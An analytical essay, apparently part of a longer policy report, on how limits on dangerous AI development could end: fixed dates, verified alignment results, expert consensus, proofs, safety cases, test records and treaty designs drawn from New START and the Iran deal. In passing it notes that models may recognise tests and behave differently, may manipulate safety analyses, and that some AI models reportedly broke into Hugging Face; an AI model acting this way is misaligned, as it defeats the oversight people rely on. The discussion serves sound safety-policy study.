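OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement twice in six months. The clause originally kept AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence, but since October 2025 the licence has covered models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies have not publicly defined. Rewriting the terms was legitimate because the companies were mostly bargaining over their own money. If a developer and a regulator renegotiated the end of a risk budget as easily, they would be bargaining over a danger to people who had no part in the talks.

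Replacing the milestone with a date is also less useful for a risk budget than it was for the revenue share. The two companies could estimate what an early or late date would cost them and adjust the price. If AGI arrives in 2028, one of them will have made a worse bargain, but the payments can still stop safely at the end of 2030. A risk budget that expired that year would leave people exposed to whatever danger remained. The total cap on payments is more like a risk budget, because both limits can be reached before the final date. But once OpenAI reaches the cap, it can stop paying and continue its business, whereas a developer that exhausts a risk budget has to stop the work that creates the risk.

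A court could have ordered OpenAI to compensate Microsoft for a false declaration of AGI, but no court could repair an irreversible catastrophe caused by a false alignment claim, and the developer might not exist to pay damages. Penalties for a false alignment claim would therefore have to apply when the judges reject it, or when someone discovers the error before it causes a disaster.

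## A verified alignment result as the end of the budget

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, reprinted in full in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports it. The ban would end only at that milestone, with no fixed date as a backstop, so it could last for decades.

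The Future of Life Institute had earlier proposed a length of time instead. In March 2023, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It does not say whether the pause should continue if six months passed without such protocols. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the regulation and oversight it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would build political support for them.

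The letter covered every system above GPT-4, while the statement covers only superintelligence. Zvi points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest critics think superintelligence is many years away. If they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development until then. It is unclear when the ban would start to apply, because superintelligence is defined in two ways. The statement describes it as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release uses "most", which developers would reach sooner.

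### A condition that follows the danger

The best argument for a safety condition is that it depends on the danger. The limits last longer if alignment turns out to be hard and end early if someone solves it early, so rule-makers do not have to forecast which will happen.

Even an unreliable test of safety can be much better than a fixed date for ending a budget. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers have a sound alignment method when the date arrives. If the limits lift regardless, there is an 80% chance that developers go ahead with the problem unsolved. If the limits lift only when the method passes a test that accepts 90% of sound methods and 10% of unsound ones, that chance falls to 8%. However, there is then a 2% chance that the limits stay in place even though the method is sound.

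Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates several conditions for relaxing limits on AI on their accuracy (how well they capture whether the risk has gone down) and verifiability. A fixed time limit scores low for accuracy and high for verifiability. Progress in safety research and society's resilience scores high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability. These are one researcher's judgements, but it does seem that conditions that track the risk more accurately are usually harder to verify.

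Zvi reports a different objection from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban, but a ban "until proven safe" worries him because he doesn't see how existing research could continue under it. Nobody can test a superintelligent system if building one is banned. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, told the institute that it was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

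A risk budget partly answers Ball, because it permits some dangerous research, which lets developers test their methods on weaker systems. Developers would still have to show that the results hold for stronger systems. Zvi, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. A milestone would need to specify that level.

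### Agreement among experts

The statement does not define a broad scientific consensus, so someone would have to decide whose opinion counts and what to ask them. Finke suggests asking experts either to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the restrictions, or to judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

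An estimate of extinction risk addresses the danger directly, but experts may disagree about it because of questions that no alignment result would settle, such as how likely terrorists are to misuse AI. A list of problems is easier to judge, but it could omit the one that matters. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

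Experts can also make the same mistake. Suppose each of ten experts has a 30% chance of wrongly accepting an unsound alignment method. If their errors are independent, the chance that seven or more accept it is about 1%. If they all rely on the same misleading test results and react in the same way, the chance is 30%. A large majority is therefore strong evidence only if its members have examined the question in different ways.

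Public support is less closely connected to the danger, because people can welcome a dangerous technology or reject a safe one. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Lifting the ban requires both scientific agreement and public support, so public opposition could prolong it after the danger had passed, but public enthusiasm alone could not end it. The main reason to include the public is that it would bear the risk. A commenter on Zvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, and suspected that the ban would last more or less forever.

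### A mathematical proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a much more exact standard in *Provably safe systems*. People would write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what an AI system must and must not do. AI would help produce a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer chips would check the proof and would not run any powerful program without a valid one.

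Under Tegmark and Omohundro's approach, developers would use neural networks, the type of system behind today's language models, to discover useful algorithms, then extract these and rewrite them as code. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the finished program to be a neural network itself, because the workings of such networks are too messy to verify.

A proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find, and checking it does not require trusting whoever found it. Even an AI trying to deceive its developers could not construct a valid proof of a false theorem. A developer would also gain nothing by trying repeatedly, because an invalid proof fails every time.

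The weak point is the specification. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A program could provably obey this rule and still let in an attacker who had persuaded an employee to reveal a password. A specification that ruled out human extinction would have to anticipate far more, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that developers begin with easier requirements. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He adds that a proof about the physical world might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

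A proof could also set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Finke mentions this option and recommends a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues for a fuller overview of provably safe AI. The limit would have to be extremely low. Suppose a proof guarantees that each output has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of being catastrophic, and a developer's models produce a billion outputs a day (both numbers are invented). The cumulative hazard could then reach 0.365 a year, which is a 31% chance of catastrophe. To guarantee a risk below 0.1% a year, the limit would have to be about three in a quadrillion.

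Even a perfect proof protects people only from the systems it covers. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global standard for hardware, so that nobody can run powerful programs without proofs. If a risk budget ended as soon as one company published a proof, other companies could continue to run unproven systems without limits. The milestone would have to require that companies adopt the method as well as discover it. According to Finke, many AI developers treat provably safe systems as intractable. If they are right, a budget that waited for one might never end.

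### A safety case that outsiders accept

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that frontier AI developers typically use: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had such capabilities, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

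Only an argument about what the model would attempt could justify ending a risk budget. A model's lack of dangerous capabilities is no evidence that its successor will lack them too. Safeguards work only while the developer maintains them, and the developer might stop once the limits are lifted. A reviewer could therefore be right to accept a safety case for today's model even though the danger has not ended.

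It is harder to get evidence about what a model would attempt than about what it can do. Some researchers hope to identify all the "features" in a model, the distinct concepts from which it computes its outputs. If they could list every feature and use the list to explain the model's behaviour, reviewers could check it for dangerous features. Finke notes that researchers have not agreed on how to turn this idea into a precise test.

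Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives some idea of how outside review might work. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. For reviews of its own risk reports, it promises to choose organisations with no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the choice. Reviewers publish their opinion, including any disagreement.

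Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Reviewers deciding whether to end a risk budget would need the power to refuse.

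They would also need evidence they could trust. Anthropic warns that by the time AI can automate AI research, it may do much of the analysis behind a safety case and may be able to manipulate the results. Companies have little practice with outside scrutiny or even with checking their own work. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks, seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

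### A period of passed tests

The easiest milestone to check would be a model passing every test over some period. For example, evaluators might require that nobody gets it to produce harmful output during six months of attempts.

Finke describes an experiment that shows how misleading a clean record can be. Zou and colleagues paid testers to attack an AI system on ten test cases. After 3,000 hours, no tester had obtained harmful output in all ten, although many had succeeded in some. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found strategies that worked in every case.

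The 3,000 hours of testing were not enough. If testers could fully defeat a system once every 1,000 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance of not succeeding in 3,000 hours. If people used that system for a million hours a day and tried just as hard to defeat it, they would succeed about 1,000 times a day.

An evaluator who relied only on the absence of catastrophes would need about 3,000 years without one to rule out a hazard above 0.1% a year with 95% confidence. Tests therefore have to look for smaller failures that would warn of larger ones, but models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

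Finke mainly objects that a quiet period under restrictions doesn't show that development would be safe without them. A developer could pass every test with a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, then train a much stronger one once the budget ends.

### When a developer can keep trying

The test in the earlier example accepts 90% of sound alignment methods and 10% of unsound ones. If there is a 20% chance that a method is sound before the test, then after one pass the probability is

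0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Out of 100 methods, 20 are sound, and 18 of those pass. The other 80 are unsound, and 8 of those pass. So only 18 of the 26 methods that pass are sound.

If the developer may try up to five independent times and report any pass, an unsound method has a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9^5). About 33 of the 80 unsound methods then pass, along with nearly all of the 20 sound ones, so a method with a reported pass has only a 38% chance of being sound. The overall chance that the limits lift with the problem unsolved rises from 8% to 33%. That is still well below the 80% for a fixed date, but the test's advantage has shrunk by about a third.

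Judges can avoid this if they know about the failures. With this test, one failure exactly cancels one pass, so if a method fails once and then passes, the probability that it is sound returns to 20%. If it fails four times and then passes, the probability is about 0.03%. Developers should therefore have to register each attempt before it begins and report every result.

Registration also lets judges set a stricter standard in advance, as clinical researchers do when they plan several looks at their data. To keep the total chance of accepting an unsound method at 10% over five attempts, judges must limit the chance at each attempt to about 2.1%. If one company's success lifted the limits for everyone, the register would have to cover the whole industry. Five companies that each tested an unsound method once, with a 10% chance of passing, would have a 41% chance of at least one pass.

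The tests need to be new each time. A developer that knows the questions can adjust its method until it passes, without making the method any sounder. If evaluators keep their tests secret and replace them after use, a second pass is additional evidence. Passing two independent tests would raise the probability that the method is sound from 20% to 95%.

But new questions do not guarantee independent errors. Suppose half of the false passes come from methods with a flaw that no test of this type can detect. Two passes then raise the probability to only about 79%, and a third does not raise it further. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a model's internal workings if the first test was based on its behaviour.

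Outside evaluators could write the tests and keep the register, so that a developer could not quietly discard its failures. They would also have to decide when a revised method counts as a new one, because the developer has a reason to describe every change as major. Earlier failures should count in full if the changes are only cosmetic, but they are weaker evidence about the new version if the developer has corrected a serious flaw.

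### Thresholds that companies judge themselves

Companies already decide whether their own models have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold adds to a developer's duties, so the developer has a reason to declare it late. If reaching a milestone lifted limits instead, the developer would have a reason to declare it early, just as OpenAI could have gained from a premature finding of AGI.

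A developer that wants limits on AI to end could use repeated testing to make a dangerous model appear safe. If a test detects a dangerous capability 90% of the time and the developer may report the most reassuring of five independent results, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of passing. People outside the company may want the limits to continue, and Finke points out that someone with that motive could deliberately cause an incident to prolong them.

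Anthropic's experience shows how hard such thresholds are to maintain. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's original pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but by then the company had revised some of the details. According to the changelog in version 3.4, in October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous capability as a trigger for stricter safeguards because it had concluded that the capabilities did not justify them. Reaching that level would instead prompt more testing.

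In May 2025, the month it first activated its next level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security those safeguards had to provide. They no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the relevant threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's protections, and that few employees could steal one. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was reducing its own duties.

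Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish.

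Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

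Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic published substantial reasons for removing the pledge, but it acted before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard. A risk budget that a developer could rewrite in the same way would offer little protection when it was most needed.

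Anthropic still promises to delay development if it is about to have a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise also lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the delay could end because a rival had caught up, even if nothing had become safer.

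This promise depends on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July 2026. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. The July version clarifies that progress must become faster than it was before, not just faster than it would be without AI. If AI doubled the speed of research while other factors halved it, the model would not cross the threshold this way. Anthropic argues that steady progress would be a reason to expect the trend to continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. It acknowledges that this has been difficult to define.

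OpenAI recently made a finding that added to its own duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

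In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards included the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold.

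The declaration had drawbacks for OpenAI, which warned that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that judges its own thresholds can therefore reach an inconvenient conclusion. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and declaring a model exceptionally capable can also attract customers. OpenAI's decision is therefore only weak evidence about how a company would behave if a declaration freed it from limits.

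### How much evidence a declaration needs

OpenAI began to strengthen its safeguards while still uncertain about Astra, and Anthropic says it has applied stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For an alignment milestone, the same caution requires assuming that the milestone has not been met, so the limits should stay if judges are uncertain whether a method is sound. The developer should carry the burden of proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend when they compare AI companies to drug companies, which must satisfy the FDA before they can sell a drug.

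The size of the remaining budget determines how strong the proof must be. Suppose a developer has used 3% of a 5% budget, leaving about 2%, and that lifting the limits while alignment is unsolved carries a 40% chance of catastrophe (an invented figure). After one pass in the earlier test, there is a 31% chance that the method is unsound, so lifting the limits carries about a 12% risk of catastrophe. To stay within the budget, the judges must be at least 95% confident that the method is sound. Two independent passes would be just enough, with a risk of 1.9%. If the tests shared the blind spot described earlier, the risk after two passes would be about 8%.

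A developer that had used none of its budget would need only 87.5% confidence, because it would have the full 5% available for the chance that the declaration was wrong. Developers that have taken less risk before the milestone can therefore end the budget on weaker evidence.

A demanding standard also has drawbacks. A sound method has a 19% chance of failing at least one of two tests, and existing models may remain dangerous while the developer prepares another attempt. If their hazard is 0.01 a year, then after one year only about 1% is left in the developer's budget, and the judges need 97.5% confidence. Three independent passes would give them 99.5% confidence, but if the third test took more than about two years, the budget would run out before the result.

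## International agreements: fixed terms, exit conditions and verified findings

A risk budget could end without an alignment result if governments agree to limit dangerous AI development, since an agreement could restrain rivals abroad that the budget doesn't cover. If the agreement also includes a rule for ending its limits, the governments drafting it face the same choice between a date and a milestone.

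### When does an agreement count as reached?

If a budget ends on "an international agreement", it could end when governments sign a text, when the text enters into force, or when inspectors confirm that the parties comply. These events can be years apart. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) gives the dates for that treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, after the US Senate had approved it. They then had seven years to reduce their forces, and both met the deadline of 5 February 2018.

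Suppose an AI treaty followed the same timetable, and the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% a year until its limits took effect. A risk budget that closed at signature would leave out the 7.5% risk between signing and the limits taking effect. A budget that closed at entry into force would leave out 6.8%. Of signature, entry into force and verified compliance, only verified compliance is evidence that developers have stopped the dangerous work.

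Verification can come sooner if the parties plan for it. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, the UN Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, certified on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the key steps.

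Verification can also stop. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia ended New START inspections and data exchanges in 2023, although both sides said they still observed the numerical limits. A budget that had ended permanently when the parties met the limits in 2018 would not have responded to this loss of verification. It would be safer to suspend a risk budget's limits only while compliance is still being verified.

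Assessors should keep counting risk in the meantime, because existing models would still carry state hazard. At 0.2% a year (an invented figure), this hazard would add 3.9% risk over 20 years, most of a 5% budget.

A vague definition of "agreement" would also make it easy to declare falsely that one had been reached. A developer that wants its budget to end, or a government that wants credit for a deal, could point to almost any joint statement. Nuclear diplomacy after New START expired in February 2026 offers two examples. That month, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August there was no arms control and no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian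 and Chinese leaders had agreed at a summit on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). As reported, neither the handshake deal nor the summit statement set a limit on warheads.

### A halt with no end date

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has no end date. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods.

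The draft agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. These limits are severe, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

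The agreement would be "of unlimited duration". A conference would review it every three years, but the review would not by itself end the agreement. Amendments would need consensus on an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. A technical body could adjust the training thresholds, but council members could veto its changes. Either government could therefore keep the limits in place.

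The articles of the draft do not specify when the limits should end. Scher and colleagues discuss this separately and suggest four conditions:

- alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in their field
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

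Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The condition about expert agreement resembles the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, and neither specifies whose opinion counts.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of, for example, five years might reduce risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they prefer an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end sooner.

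Requiring consensus protects against a false declaration but can also delay a sound one. Suppose each of the two governments has a 30% chance of accepting a false claim that the danger is over and an 80% chance of accepting a true one. If they judge independently, both will accept a false claim 9% of the time and a true one 64% of the time. MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the decision to a 15-member council, where a majority could have changed the training limits over the objections of the United States or China.

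A country could also leave, but it would have to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests and give 12 months' notice. During those months it would have to surrender or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, other countries could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, using military force as a last resort.

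These terms are much harsher than those of most treaties, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a major power were willing to accept the consequences of leaving, other countries could count on only a year's warning, or less if it broke the agreement without giving notice.

### Does the draft lack an exit plan?

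Some researchers would prefer to continue AI development slowly under tight control. They object that the draft has no real exit plan, because it restricts research that could help end the halt. They think alignment research would go faster if researchers could study more capable models and use them as assistants. They also worry that a halt lasting decades would break down before anyone finished the work.

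Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body with the power to change the rules. This body can let development resume once researchers can make a credible case that a system is safe, and its members will know far more than anyone drafting conditions today. It could also allow particular experiments that need more computing power.

The reply is a good defence of leaving the exact conditions open, but it doesn't settle whether researchers can meet any condition in time. Suppose the agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. If alignment takes 20 years, the agreement has a 46% chance of collapsing first. If work on stronger models cut that time to 10 years, the chance would fall to 26%.

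However, the stronger models would also be dangerous. If they carried a 3% annual risk of catastrophe for those 10 years, the chance of either a collapse or a catastrophe would be about 45%, almost the same as before. A smaller risk might also cancel the benefit, because a collapse would not always lead to catastrophe. The objection therefore depends on whether developers can control the stronger models, and MIRI's researchers doubt they can.

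### Finke's criteria for ending an agreement

Finke writes mainly about ending the agreement. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power developers may use to train an AI system, while some less capable countries have not joined. Governments could relax the cap in steps, and he proposes four criteria for judging the conditions that would trigger a step.

He gives the most weight to accuracy, or how well a condition tracks the risk. An accurate condition has to keep tracking the risk even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer, or when opponents of AI try to prolong the limits. Sovereignty comes second, because governments may change their minds about AI quickly and are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them no way out. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition has been met and trusts the evidence. He gives the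 least weight to precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He rates seven options:

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
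| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's resilience) is the only option rated high for accuracy, and a fixed time limit is the only one rated high for precedent.

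An agreement with no exit condition, such as MIRI's draft, gets a medium rating for accuracy. If every party must consent before the limits end, their consent probably means the risk has fallen, but the limits might also outlast the danger. Finke also points out that some conditions give one country power over the outcome. For example, if the limits end only when a particular state joins a global AI project, that state can prolong them by staying out.

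Finke gives no formula for combining the ratings, and they do little to support his recommendation to specify the conditions later. He leaves that option's accuracy and verifiability unrated because they depend on conditions nobody has written yet.

### Five years to write the exit conditions

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The member countries would have to accept the conditions, to keep them from being too lax or too strict. If the countries could not agree by the end of year five, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

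He takes the two-stage structure from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its members first committed mainly to research, then agreed to binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so he would impose the restrictions at the start and leave only the exit conditions for later. Experience under the limits might also help the organisation write better conditions.

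Both Finke and MIRI's researchers therefore leave the milestone for better-informed people to define. If those people fail to agree, the halt continues under MIRI's draft, whereas Finke's agreement ends after five years unless its members agree to extend it. The five-year limit is thus a backstop date that lifts the restrictions. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wants unrestricted development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire.

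Unanimity would be hard to reach even among governments acting in good faith. An agreement between NATO's 32 members and China would have 33 parties. If each had a 98% chance of accepting a set of conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accepted would be only 51%. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough. This would help if the group were small and included the leading AI powers.

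In the earlier backstop example, lifting the limits after five years led to a 42% risk over ten years, and lifting them after seven would reduce it to 31%. The risk falls only because two years of unrestricted development move beyond the ten-year period, so the two-year extension helps only if people use the time well.

Finke also warns that AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to speed up. Under a cap on computing power, they could still improve their algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could reach the same capability with 1/243 of the computation. If it had also built data centres in readiness, capability could jump when the cap ended.

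The hazard just after expiry could then be higher than it would have been without an agreement. Governments could extend the limits to cover such preparations, but this would make them harder to enforce. With a known end date, lobbyists could also time their pressure on governments. These are good reasons not to let a risk budget lapse on a date that developers can plan around.

The strongest argument for a fixed term is that governments might not sign anything longer. A signed five-year agreement reduces risk more than an unlimited one that every major power refuses. Five years of limits could also give governments time to build the inspection system that any later milestone would need.

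Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in MIRI's draft. In his example, a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre powerful enough to catch up. Companies have built such centres in as little as four months, so a longer notice period could leave members unable to respond in time. MIRI's researchers want a long notice period to allow time to disable the departing country's chips, and a shorter one would leave less time for this.

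### New START ends on its date

New START had a fixed term much like the one Finke recommends. Article XIV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set the term at ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The treaty would end earlier if a new agreement on strategic weapons replaced it. Either country could also withdraw on three months' notice if it stated the extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests.

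While it was in force, the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026).

According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States and Russia extended the treaty by the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation two years later. In September 2025, it proposed that both sides observe the main limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

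No other agreement had replaced New START when it expired. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that Russia considered both sides free to choose their next steps. President Trump wanted a better treaty that included China, but China refused to negotiate because it had far fewer warheads than Russia or the US. The limits ended when nuclear risk was, according to the UN secretary-general, the highest in decades.

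The US government defended the expiry. Fox News quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, as saying that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States or the world even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. A fixed term lets governments drop an agreement that no longer fits the danger, but in this case they had no replacement ready.

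The expiry may prove less harmful than it first appeared. Experts told NPR they did not expect an immediate arms race. Others worried more about the loss of information. In NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns that each country might add hundreds of warheads for fear that the other is doing the same. It is too early to tell how much the expiry has raised the risk of war.

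The fixed date made it easier for the limits to end. A government that wanted to end the treaty only had to decline to negotiate a replacement, instead of giving notice and defending its reasons for withdrawing. An AI agreement could avoid this by keeping its limits in force until a successor takes effect. A government could still withdraw, but it would have to do so openly and give the others time to prepare.

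### The Iran deal: dates and inspectors' findings

Finke reports that none of the treaties he surveyed specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. His survey does not include the Iran deal, which tied the end of several restrictions to a mix of dates and inspectors' findings. The timetable in *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), starts from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, when the deal took effect.

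| Stage | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Day | The IAEA verifies that Iran has taken a list of specified steps | 16 January 2016 |
| Transition Day | Eight years pass, or the IAEA reaches its "Broader Conclusion", whichever is earlier | 18 October 2023 |
| Termination Day | Ten years pass, provided that earlier UN sanctions have not returned | Due on 18 October 2025 |

Implementation Day depended on a milestone and had no backstop date. Before receiving the main relief from sanctions, Iran had to reduce its capacity to enrich uranium and take other steps. Iran wanted that relief, so it had a strong reason to act quickly and let inspectors confirm the results. The IAEA confirmed them 90 days after Adoption Day.

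The Broader Conclusion is a much wider finding that all nuclear material in Iran remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, inspectors must judge whether Iran is hiding anything, which is harder than checking a list of declared equipment. The IAEA did not reach this conclusion before the eight years ended.

The same would probably be true of an AI agreement. Inspectors could confirm fairly soon that every known cluster of more than 16 advanced chips, the threshold in MIRI's draft, was in a monitored facility, but they would need much longer to establish that no country had a secret project.

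The backstop date also weakened Iran's reason to seek the Broader Conclusion. Iran was due to receive the next round of relief after eight years even without that finding. A finding in year three would have brought the relief forward by five years, but one in year seven would have brought it forward by only one. Similarly, a developer whose limits will lift on a backstop date even without a demanding test has less reason to submit to one as the date approaches.

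The deal had broken down long before Transition Day, for reasons that had little to do with this design. The United States announced its withdrawal on 8 May 2018 (Council of the EU, *Iran's nuclear agreement*), and Iran began to breach its obligations in July 2019 (USIP, *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*). By July 2022 the head of the IAEA was warning that Iran's programme was "galloping ahead" while his inspectors had very limited visibility. The Iran deal is therefore poor evidence of how the milestone would have worked if all parties had complied.

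The Iran nuclear deal is better evidence of what happens when a fixed date arrives after an agreement has failed. On 18 October 2023 a set of UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired as scheduled, even though inspectors were further than before from the "Broader Conclusion" that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The EU was due to lift some of its own sanctions on the same day but kept them, citing Iran's breaches. It could do so because its sanctions would end only if it adopted new legal measures, whereas the UN restrictions ended automatically. A risk budget with a backstop date would be safer if lifting the limits required a fresh decision.

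### How the UN sanctions returned

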